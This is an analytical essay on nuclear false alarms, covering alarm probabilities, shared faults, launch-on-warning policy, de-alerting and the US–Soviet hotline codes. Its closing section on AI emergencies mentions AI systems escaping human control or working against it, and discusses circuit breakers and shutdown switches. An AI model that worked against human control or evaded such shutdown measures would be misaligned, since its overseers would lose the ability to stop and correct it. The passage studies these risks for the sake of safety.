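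Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, the sensors always detect it, and false alarms arrive at the 1979 rate of 78 a year. Over 1,000 years, there would be 78,000 false alarms and one real one. An independent check that never misses an attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000 would leave 78 false alarms for each real one. A second independent check with the same accuracy would reduce the 78 to 0.078, so an alarm that passed both would be about 93 percent likely to be real.

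In this example, a check that errs once in 1,000 times makes the alarm about 1.3 percent likely to be real, not 99.9 percent, because there were so many false alarms to begin with.

Nobody knows the true rate of attacks. If it were one in 10,000 years, an alarm that passed both checks would be 56 percent likely to be real. If it were one in 100 years, the alarm would be over 99 percent likely to be real. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for estimating them.

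### One fault, two confirmations

The example also assumes that the checks are independent. If one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that also makes the first check confirm it every time, then 7,800 of the 78,000 false alarms pass automatically, and about 70 of the others pass through ordinary error. The ratio after the first check is then about 7,870 to 1, not 78 to 1.

| Evidence | False alarms per real attack | Chance that the alarm is real |
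|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 78,000 | 0.001% |
| One independent check | 78 | 1.3% |
| Two independent checks | 0.078 | 93% |
| One check, which shares a fault with one alarm in ten | 7,870 | 0.01% |
| The same, plus a second check free of the fault | 7.9 | 11% |
| Two checks that both share the fault | 7,800 | 0.01% |

Making the first check more accurate would barely help, because the 7,800 alarms from the shared fault would still get through even if the check never made an ordinary error.

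A rate of one in ten may be too pessimistic. NORAD guessed that there were two or three computer or communications errors a year, or about one for every 30 possible threats, and not every such error would corrupt a check. But even a rate of one in 30 would leave about 2,700 false alarms for each real attack after the first check.

Requiring two sensors to agree gives much less protection if their false alarms are not independent. Marsh assumed that the sensors produce one false alarm a year, at random, and calculated how often two would overlap for long enough to cause a mistaken launch. For a supposed ICBM attack, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first, leaving three minutes to launch. The chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so the expected wait is more than 19,000 years. If a single sensor were enough, the expected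 wait would be about one year. But if just one in 1,000 of these false alarms came from a fault that affected both sensors, the wait for a double alarm would fall to less than 1,000 years.

Marsh took the rate of one a year from the six Threat Assessment Conferences, but at least two of those, in November 1979 and June 1980, came from computer and communications faults, not sensor faults. The calculation therefore treats the most worrying kind of fault as an ordinary one. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, raised this problem in 1987. According to a summary by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Carter thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false reports on the same day, but warned that if they shared a failure mode, the "system may defeat itself".

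At NORAD, the shared parts were computers and displays. In June 1980, the other command posts could check the supposed ICBMs independently through direct lines from the satellites. But the northern radars reported only through NORAD, whose messages were the ones in doubt. In September 1985, GAO told Congress that the general state of the warning system was somewhat similar to what it had found four years earlier, although the chip and the test procedures no longer caused trouble.

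Two sensors can also agree because both have correctly detected something that is not an attack. *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a 2016 paper by Barrett for RAND, gives the example of an American ICBM that carries a conventional warhead. Russian satellites would detect its exhaust and Russian radars would track it, but neither could tell which kind of warhead it carried. So dual phenomenology, which screens out moonrise and sunlight on clouds, would not prevent a false alarm caused by a real missile whose purpose is misunderstood.

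### Missed attacks and false alarms

Engineers could reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, such as a brighter plume or a longer radar track, before the system reports a launch. But the system would then miss some real launches that give a weak signal. Accepting weaker signals would catch more real launches but cause more false alarms.

Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms from 78 a year to eight but misses one real attack in ten. In the example above, this would prevent 700,000 false alarms and miss one attack every 10,000 years. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on what follows an alarm. A Missile Display Conference takes duty officers a few minutes, so it makes sense to hold one on weak evidence. Launching missiles requires far stronger evidence because a mistake would do much more harm.

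Requiring confirmation also increases the chance of dismissing a real attack. The checks in the example never miss an attack, but real checks sometimes do. If each of two checks independently missed one attack in 20, a rule that required both would reject about one real attack in ten. An enemy could try to cause such an error by disabling a radar before it could confirm the satellites' report.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair as saying that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. This makes it harder for an enemy to blind the system, but it also lets a broken sensor raise an alarm. Barrett describes a scenario in which a Russian satellite spots flares near American missile fields, which could be launches, fires at a gas plant or sunlight on clouds.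 Orbital debris then destroys the satellite, and Russian officers have to decide whether the loss was an accident or sabotage.

The opposite worry is that officers who see only false alarms will stop expecting a real one. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that disbelief in a surprise first strike has made American attack warning complacent, and calls for training operators to handle actual surprise. The arithmetic in the example gives this argument some support, because an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 78,000 times before being wrong once. A long record of correct dismissals is therefore poor evidence that a crew would recognize an attack.

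### What a few more minutes buy

Marsh wrote that nobody can make one kind of error less likely without making the other more likely. That is true if the evidence is fixed. With more time, officers can gather more evidence and make both errors less likely, but every check uses up some of that time.

In Marsh's timeline, the first conference takes about two minutes, including a call to the sensor site, and a second type of sensor detects the missile between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. In an ICBM attack, the president would have about 20 minutes to decide without waiting for the second detection, or about 17 after waiting if that detection came late. These figures are generous because they assume that launching the missiles takes three minutes, and Marsh thought six more realistic. In an attack by submarine missiles with a 12-minute flight, the president would have two and a half minutes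 if the second detection came early and none if it came late.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler assume that the share of alarms still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time officers take to resolve one. Their central figure for *y* is 3.5 minutes, so the number of unresolved alarms halves every 2.4 minutes. The table applies this formula to the decision times in an appendix by Barrett and colleagues, with the most likely value first and the range in brackets.

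| Apparent attack | Minutes to decide, acting on one type of sensor | Minutes to decide, waiting for two | Alarms unresolved in the time allowed by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs at the United States | 20 (15–25.5) | 15 (8–22.5) | 0.3% |
| SLBMs at the United States | 3 (0–5.5) | 0 (0–2.5) | 40% |
| ICBMs at Russia | 16 (9–23) | 11 (2–20) | 1% |
| SLBMs at Russia | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) | nearly 100% |

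By this estimate, extra minutes help most when little time is available. The first three minutes are enough to resolve more than half of all alarms, while going from 15 minutes to 20 resolves only another 1 percent.

The formula probably understates how often alarms take a long time to resolve. On June 3, 1980, NORAD took 29 minutes from the first false display to formally report that there was no attack, although officers had recognized the mistake much sooner. If formal reports followed the formula, a delay that long would occur about once in 4,000 alarms. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about resolution times needs checking against real data.

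Extra minutes also help only if they bring new information. Officers who spend ten minutes rereading a display controlled by a faulty computer learn nothing new. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, study an analyst's choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. They distinguish independent signals from correlated ones because waiting for a correlated signal uses up time and adds little to what the analyst already knows.

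### How a crisis weakens doubt

An alarm should be more believable in a crisis, because an attack was more likely before it sounded. Suppose leaders think an attack is 100 times as likely as in the original example. They would then put the chance that an alarm is real, after it has passed one independent check, at 56 percent instead of 1.3 percent, although the sensors haven't changed. If they are wrong and an attack is no more likely than in the original example, the alarm is still false 78 times out of 79.

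Official estimates of the risk of nuclear use can rise very high in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in the fall of 2022, American intelligence estimated a 50 percent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. That forecast was about battlefield use in Ukraine, not a missile attack on the United States, but officers who had heard it would have found any alarm about Russian missiles harder to dismiss.

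According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from either satellites or radars would be enough to justify that assessment.

Giving intelligence the same weight as an independent sensor is a strong assumption. In the example, confirmation by an independent sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000. To match that, a crisis would have to make an attack about 1,000 times as likely, or roughly a 4 percent chance over a two-week standoff. That figure is arguable for something like the Cuban missile crisis but much too high for a milder dispute. The exaggerated reports that Soviet agents sent in for Operation RYaN also show how unreliable this kind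 of intelligence can be.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues combined these factors to estimate the yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia, meaning a war that begins when one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together to cause an accident. For each type of false alarm, they multiplied its yearly rate by the probability of each further failure on the way to a launch, then added up the results. The main inputs were:

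- **False alarms.** They used NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russian rates were similar.
- **Crises.** They put the chance of a US–Russian crisis at between 0 and 6 percent a year, most likely 2 percent, and its length at 13 to 30 days.
- **Evidence.** They assumed that both countries would wait for two types of sensor in calm periods, which they call launch under attack, and act on one in a crisis, which they call launch on warning. Both mean launching before the first warhead lands.
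- **The leader's choice.** If a false alarm reached the top, the leader would launch in one case out of three on average in a calm period, and in one out of two in a crisis.

The inputs are very uncertain, so the researchers ran the model 10,000 times with different values for them. The average result was a 2 percent chance of war per year and the median was 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 0.02 and 7 percent. Over a century, the low end of that range adds up to about a 2 percent chance of war, while the high end makes war almost certain. Assuming that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times lowers the average to 1 percent per year and the median to 0.3 percent.

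The weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. Nobody has a record of leaders launching or refusing to launch on false alarms, so Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Counting this as a refusal to launch lowers the average from one in two to one in three. But Yeltsin may never have faced that decision. If he didn't, the average returns to one in two, so learning that the alarm was less serious would raise the estimated chance that a leader launches.

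False-alarm rates cause a similar problem. The researchers note that when fewer alarms are on record, there is less evidence that officers stop them, so the model assigns each alarm a higher chance of reaching top leaders. They think they probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, but that the total could still be too low because the model leaves out many ways the system could fail. The alarm data were already 30 years old in 2013 because NORAD stopped publishing its counts in the mid-1980s.

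History is only a loose check on estimates of the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one is grounds for rejecting a yearly risk above about 8 percent. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through 37 years without such a war would still be nearly one in two.

Other estimates measure different things. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Such a figure is easy to reach. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 possible threats, and if officers failed to resolve one in 30 before time ran out, the chance of at least one failure would be about 50 percent. But a leader who faces an unresolved alarm can still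 decline to launch, and Marsh criticized an earlier version of their work for treating retaliation as automatic.

Martin Hellman estimated the risk of deterrence failing from all causes, not just false alarms, at around 1 percent a year. That is similar to Barrett and colleagues' median, but the similarity is weak support for either number because Barrett's team borrowed some of his assumptions about crises. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman considers a detailed analysis of this kind promising but says it needs significant further research.

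More recent work suggests that experts disagree widely about how likely a crisis is to escalate. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment asked 36 specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate this for various imaginary crises. Each crisis had already killed 25 people, so the results concern deliberate escalation more than false alarms. For one crisis with China, the estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by a factor of about 10^20. One participant's figures implied a chance of about 1 in 11, and another's implied practically zero. Expertise made no difference to how high or low people's estimates were. Two advisers who disagreed that much could draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm, even after several independent checks.

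Models like these are more useful for comparing remedies than for measuring the danger. Barrett and colleagues modeled what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that an SLBM would take as long to arrive as an ICBM. In their model, the median yearly risk fell from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent, or to 0.5 percent if only one country did it. These figures depend on the same doubtful inputs, but a lower risk makes sense because alarms about nearby submarines leave the least time to find a mistake. Each country would have to convince the other that its submarines had moved. The researchers also warn that a country could exploit this trust by secretly bringing a submarine back for a surprise attack.

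## The dispute over keeping missiles ready to launch on warning

Keeping submarines farther away would give leaders more time to decide. A government could also remove the deadline by giving up the plan to launch before the first warhead lands. American officials have argued about launching on warning since the Eisenhower administration. The United States added the option to its war plan in 1979, although several officials who supported it thought depending on it was dangerous.

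### From McNamara's refusal to Reagan's directive

During the Kennedy administration, General Bernard Schriever, who ran weapons development for the Air Force, told McNamara that infrared satellites would allow the United States to launch on warning. According to a witness's later recollection, quoted by the National Security Archive, McNamara was "furious" and replied that the country would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. In August 1962 McNamara rejected the satellite program, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important.

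In a 1961 letter, he assured a senator that 15 minutes of warning was enough to launch many of the missiles. His outburst doesn't contradict that letter, because it was about what he would allow the forces to do rather than what they were able to do.

Military planners kept returning to launching on warning. In 1968, Strategic Air Command studied a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarine missiles would explode above the Minuteman fields to keep the American missiles from taking off. Its planners thought "fire on warning" was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". The next year, some senators who opposed missile defenses suggested launching on warning as another way to save the silos. President Nixon's staff prepared to dismiss this as "dangerous and irresponsible", because half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. The new satellites might produce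 only one false alarm a year, but even that would be far too many if the force launched on satellite data alone.

Harold Brown, who in 1970 was president of Caltech and a delegate to the arms talks with Moscow, made the argument that eventually prevailed. He wrote that being able to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He admitted that launching on warning was not a "sure tactic" and did not necessarily want it as a doctrine. K. Wayne Smith, an official on Nixon's national security staff, objected that in a crisis the tactic might push one side or the other into acting too soon.

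By 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and top Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow unsure whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". The Air Force planned to prove that launch on warning was possible by firing a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite signal, but the deputy defense secretary canceled the demonstration. Launch crews were already rehearsing, and Blair recalled practicing launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974.

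When Brown became defense secretary, his own staff had doubts about launch on warning. A 1978 Pentagon study found that it might strengthen deterrence but rejected it as a way to preserve the ICBM force. The president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, its analysts wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, took a similar position that October in a paper that Burr later published with heavy deletions. He thought it useful to remind Soviet leaders that the missiles might be gone when their attack arrived, but called reliance on launch on warning "not an acceptable option".

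Launch under attack, as the Joint Chiefs defined it, entered the war plan anyway a year later. Pentagon planners described it as an interim measure until they could make the ICBMs less vulnerable, but during the 1980s they enlarged it, adding bombers and submarine missiles to what had been a Minuteman-only attack.

Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear targeting, PD-59, called for pre-planned options to launch on warning, though it did not make doing so American policy. The National Security Archive notes that the call for these options never leaked to the press. Reagan replaced the directive the following year with the *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. He kept the rule against relying on an irrevocable launch on warning, but ordered that the United States leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond to a warning.

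Later presidents were uneasy about keeping missiles ready to launch on warning, but they left the posture in place. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the capacity for a quick launch an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", according to Burr. Barack Obama called for nuclear planning to rely less on launch under attack.

### What the option might deter

An attacker who expects to find empty silos has little reason to aim at them, because the attack would use up many warheads on silos whose missiles were already on their way. This can deter an attack even if the president isn't eager to launch, since the attacker only has to doubt that the president would wait. For this reason, RAND analysts argued in 1975 that the United States should develop the ability to launch on warning but should not announce a policy of using it. They did not think the survival of the ICBMs was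 worth "such an awesome commitment".

Supporters also think critics exaggerate the danger of false alarms. An article on Warrior Maven, a defense news site, responds to William Perry, a former defense secretary who wants to retire the ICBMs. It cites Hart and Goldwater's finding that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference. In nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars, the author has also never heard of a threat conference at which anyone asked a president to consider using a nuclear weapon. This agrees with the record of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis, since those alarms came in calmer times.

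Keeping the option to launch on warning is worth its risk only if it lowers the chance of a deliberate attack by more than it raises the chance of a mistaken launch, assuming the resulting wars would be equally destructive. If a deliberate attack on the United States would come once in 1,000 years without the option, then even preventing every such attack would lower the annual risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for a mistaken war was 0.9 percent a year. If half of that risk comes from American launches, the option adds more than four times as much risk as it removes. At the low end of their range, 0.02 percent, the American half is only 0.01 percent, and the option would be worth having.

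Nobody can settle the dispute with numbers this uncertain. The example shows that the supporters' case depends heavily on whether the option to launch on warning would prevent attacks that nothing else would, but the United States has other weapons that would survive a first strike.

### Odom's memo and the danger in a crisis

On October 3, 1979, hours after the false track at Mount Hebo, Odom told Brzezinski that he was describing the alarm as background for another memo on the war plan. That memo followed five days later. Odom (1979), in *Launch From Under Attack*, called the new option "most unwise" and asked Brzezinski to have Brown withdraw it, for four reasons:

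- **Warning.** The warning system was not good enough to establish that the ICBMs were under attack. Odom was more troubled by the high probability that the Soviet Union would attack and disable the system.
- **Targets.** The missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional forces. He could not see what this would achieve beyond provoking a major Soviet response.
- **Fratricide.** If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first would destroy many of the second wave's warheads.
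- **Publicity.** If word of the option leaked, it would look like an admission of strategic inferiority, and it would contradict the official policy of controlling escalation.

The National Security Archive remarks that the November alarm, a few weeks later, showed how useful the satellites were for disproving a false warning. That only partly answers Odom's worry. In November all the sensors were working and detected nothing, but he was worried about a real attack in which the Soviet Union had disabled some of them and the missing data would be hard to interpret.

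His point about targets was strong but somewhat overstated. About 200 SS-18s carried enough warheads to attack every Minuteman silo. The Soviet Union had some 1,400 ICBMs, so many of its silos would still have been full after such an attack. But planners would have needed to know which ones, and to change their own missiles' targets within minutes. Fratricide is less obvious but matters more for the president's choice, because launching a few missiles early, which might seem a cautious compromise, would make a later, better-informed attack less effective. The Archive thinks the memo probably never went beyond Brzezinski's desk.

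In 1970 Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary known as a hawk, said that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during a "time of intense crisis", even though he shared its supporters' fear for the silos. He thought the country might still be forced into it if the Minuteman force became vulnerable. The alternatives he saw were to build a first-strike capability or to give up land-based missiles and move entirely to sea.

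Supporters could reply that the option is needed most in a crisis, when a real attack is most likely. But it would also be most dangerous then, because false alarms are most believable and leaders have the strongest reason to act on them.

Blair's objection was more about habit than plans. He said that in the early 1970s "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing". If so, habit added to the "jamming" that pushed presidents toward an early launch. Reagan's rule against relying on an irrevocable launch left the final choice to the president but did little to reduce that pressure.

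### Do submarines remove the need to hurry?

The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads, including 970 on submarine missiles, 400 on ICBMs and 300 at bomber bases, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' estimate as summarized in UNDEF's *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). If a surprise attack destroyed every ICBM, every bomber and half of the submarine warheads (some submarines would be in port), about 485 warheads would be left, enough to destroy any country's major cities. The president could therefore retaliate without having to launch within minutes.

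Defenders of the ICBMs have a good argument for keeping the missiles, but it does not require a policy of launching them on warning. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that if the United States gave up its ICBMs, an enemy could destroy the bombers at their bases and the submarines in port with relatively few weapons. Hundreds of silos force an attacker to use hundreds more warheads, whether or not the president would launch on warning.

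A more serious difficulty is that the submarines may survive when the president and the communication links do not. A president who fears being killed before giving an order has a reason to hurry even if every submarine is safe. The 1978 study noted that launch under attack would itself require a way to transfer authority quickly to a successor who understood the warning system. The most direct remedy is a command system that survives the first strike, which Odom also recommended in June 1980.

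China cannot yet threaten the American silos as the Soviet Union could. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. Aiming two warheads at each of 400 American missiles would take 800. Russia has enough, so for now it is the only country that poses the "use or lose" problem.

American submarines do nothing to slow decisions in Moscow or Beijing, however, and may speed them up by threatening Russian and Chinese silos at short range. Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) makes a related criticism of "damage limitation", the American requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch. A country that believes its missiles are about to be destroyed has a reason to launch them sooner, so the rushed decision that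 most threatens the United States may be one made by another government.

### American, Russian and Chinese postures in late 2026

A government can have the equipment to launch on warning but no plans to do it, or have plans but no policy of relying on them. The three countries differ most in what they have said publicly.

| | Capability | Option in plans | Public policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, since 1979 | Keeps the capability but does not rely on it |
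| Russia | Yes | Very probably | Permits nuclear use on reliable warning of a missile attack |
| China | Developing | American officials think so | No first use of nuclear weapons |

The Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the last formal American statement on the issue, kept the ability to launch during a nuclear attack but said that the United States did not rely on a launch-under-attack policy for a credible response. The review seems to use "launch under attack" for any launch while an attack is in progress. The Trump administration chose not to write a new review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

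Colby is leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. It would give the president more options for limited nuclear strikes in regional wars and put less emphasis on damage limitation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). The public previews in August announced no change to ICBM readiness. Less emphasis on damage limitation might give Russia and China less reason to launch early. More plans for limited strikes could have the opposite effect, because Russian or Chinese officers who detected a single missile would have more reason to think it was nuclear.

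President Putin said in October 2018 that Russia would retaliate once its warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for its territory. Russia's published 2020 doctrine lists reliable data about such a launch among the conditions that allow nuclear use, and Putin kept that condition in the version he approved in November 2024. The doctrine allows a Russian leader to launch before the warheads land but doesn't require it. Readers can't tell from it how Russian commanders would weigh a doubtful warning.

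The best official evidence about China's policy comes from the United States. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Gebara (2026), an American Air Force general, described a Chinese "policy shift toward a launch-on-warning or early-warning counterstrike posture". Citing the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, he added that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new missile silos. A general testifying about American nuclear programs has reasons to stress the threat, but the silos make his account plausible because they give China the same problem the United States had in the 1970s.

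China can in principle combine launch on warning with its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as long as every warning is correct. If it launched on a false warning, it would unintentionally break that promise. China is also new to launch on warning and lacks most of the experience with false alarms that, over decades, taught American and Russian officers to doubt the warnings on their screens.

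### Taking the option out of the plans

The simplest remedy is Odom's proposal to remove the option to launch on warning. The main objection is that this would weaken deterrence and take a choice away from the president.

The first half of the objection is weaker than it looks. A foreign government cannot read American war plans, but it can see that Minuteman missiles launch quickly and that satellites would detect an attack. Those facts would create most of the doubt that Brown wanted, even without a plan to launch on warning. But the danger of a mistaken launch comes largely from the plans, rehearsals and briefings. A president could therefore drop the option and keep much of its deterrent effect.

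Because of the same secrecy, Russian officers could not verify the change, so they would have no reason to relax their own posture. And as long as the missiles could still launch in minutes, a frightened president could order an attack under another plan. No president is publicly known to have removed the option.

### Lowering the missiles' readiness

Engineers could make a fast launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads apart from the missiles or by disabling a part that takes hours to replace. If nobody could launch for a day, a false alarm that officers could disprove in 30 minutes would not cause a launch. Blair spent years arguing for steps like these.

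Both sides have taken weapons off alert once on a large scale. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the American bombers and 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded by doing the same with about 500 ICBMs. Both countries were about to retire many of these missiles anyway. American bombers have not returned to routine alert, so crews would no longer be waiting beside loaded aircraft during a false alarm like the one in June 1980. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. That agreement does little about false alarms, because crews can restore the targets almost at once.

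The strongest objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could start a race to restore their readiness. Each government might fear that the other was secretly putting its warheads back, and hurry to do the same. The country that finished first would briefly have an advantage and might be tempted to use it. The Obama administration gave this reason in 2010 for keeping the ICBMs on alert.

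How serious the race would be depends on each country's other nuclear forces. With several hundred warheads at sea, the United States could lose the race and still retaliate, so an enemy would gain little by striking first. Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land, so it has more to fear. Inspections could reduce suspicion on both sides, but New START, the last treaty that provided for inspections of American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. Liang and Flatoff, in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, found little sign of diplomacy on a successor.

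The timing of the known false alarms favors lower readiness. All four major ones came outside a crisis, when neither side would have had a reason to rush warheads back onto its missiles, so lower readiness would have protected against each of them. It would protect much less during a confrontation, because leaders would probably have already ordered the warheads put back.

Congress has made the question largely theoretical. Burr notes that defense laws since 1996 have barred the executive branch from taking the missile force off alert on its own. Annual defense laws in the 2020s have contained similar bans.

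### Keeping assessment apart from response

The United States has kept this separation. NORAD judges the warning, and Strategic Command has replaced Strategic Air Command. Passing a judgment between two headquarters takes some time, and the separation helps only if the president hears from both. By Blair's account, that has not always happened. A rule requiring the NORAD commander to be on the line and to state what the sensors have not detected would take seconds to follow and would be much easier to adopt than a treaty.

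### Launch notices and shared warning data

An officer who expects a launch is less likely to mistake it for an attack. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the Soviet launches near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 were "not unusual". They led to a Threat Assessment Conference only because the area where one missile might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union had to announce a launch in advance only if the missile would fly beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country.

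The United States and the Soviet Union closed much of this gap in 1988 by agreeing to give at least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two countries had agreed to set up the year before. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue sending launch notices. The 1988 agreement is separate, so it did not expire with New START.

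A government could use a notice to disguise an attack as a test, but this would work poorly for a large attack because officers expecting one missile would see hundreds. The 1995 failure is more instructive, since Norway sent a notice that apparently never reached the people watching the radar. The agreement also leaves out other nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* reports that in May 2026 France, Britain and the United States called for talks on measures such as a notification mechanism for ballistic missile and space launches. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to give the American center a permanent legal basis, according to Congressional Research Service analysts.

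Sharing live warning data would go further, because it could help with launches that nobody had announced. Russian and American officers tried it for a few weeks around New Year 2000, working together at a base in Colorado in case computers misread the date and produced false warnings. The permanent center planned for Moscow never opened. Forden's objection, that Russia would not trust American data about an American attack, applies to any such center. Shared data would be more convincing about a third country's rocket, like Norway's, because neither side would have a motive to lie.

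### Six coded messages

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Stanley Center (2020) describes how these delays made the crisis harder to manage and worried both sides. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline, which carried typed text for decades. They modernized it under agreements in 1971, 1984 and 1988, according to FAS's *Hotline*.

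Even the hotline was slow for a missile warning. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977) estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Translating an incoming message had usually taken about ten minutes. A question and a written answer would therefore take about 20 minutes, not counting the time Soviet officials needed to translate the question and find out what had happened.

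In September 1976 the two governments signed a protocol to save some of that time. It took effect in March 1977 and apparently stayed secret until the Carter library released it in 2013, according to National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Each side held the full text of six prepared messages, so the sender had to transmit only a code word and a number:

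| Code | Meaning | Asks for clarification? |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident or unauthorized act may have detonated a nuclear weapon | No |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Yes |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with our warning systems or related communications | Yes |
| ATOM 444 | Our missile, which carries no nuclear weapon, has gone off course | No |
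| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident | Yes |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and we want to prevent a misunderstanding | No |

The codes for volunteering information are more useful. A government that sends ATOM 444 at once, with details of the missile's path, gives the other side something to compare with its own radar. ATOM 222 can arrive quickly, but the explanation still has to be written and translated, and a leader facing a submarine attack might have only six minutes. A government that really had attacked would also deny it. Worse, the other side would learn from the message that its rival may be about to retaliate, and could put its own forces on alert.

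The published White House papers on the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 do not mention anyone sending one of these codes. Brezhnev's protest in 1979 relied on press reports, which suggests that Washington had not told him. American officers dismissed the November alarm in under six minutes, so they may have seen no need to send one. But a short message about the fighters and the command plane that had taken off would have answered part of his complaint.

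The protocol remains in force as long as the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which has no end date. It should therefore still bind Russia, though it is unclear whether duty officers in either capital still train to use the codes. The hotline still exists, but in November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the line between the two presidents was not in use.

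The United States and China also have direct lines, including one between their defense ministries. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

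## Automatic responses to suspected AI emergencies

A missile's flight time sets the deadline for responding to a missile warning, but nobody knows how much time there would be to respond to a suspected AI emergency. Such an emergency would involve unconfirmed signs that an AI system is out of control or that someone is using it for a large attack. Specialists' guesses about the deadline range from minutes to years. Some specialists have nevertheless proposed responses that would begin automatically, or before anyone had time to check the signs.

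The proposed responses range from a company stopping its own AI system to a government cutting off networks or computers that other people use, or even sabotaging or bombing a rival country's AI project. A mistaken stop at one company may waste a day's work, while a mistaken strike could start a war, so an argument for acting quickly in one case does not apply to the other.

Nobody has settled what should count as an alarm, either. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It still recommends that AI developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures.

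### Stopping one's own system

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental incidents, in which AI systems interact too fast or too widely for people to oversee them, from adversarial ones, in which a system works against human control. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly. American stock markets use them when prices fall suddenly, and nuclear reactors use them when readings leave the safe range. An AI company could install a switch that shuts a system down, a limit on how fast it makes decisions, or a checkpoint where a person has to approve the next step. If the breaker fails, the system should disconnect by default.

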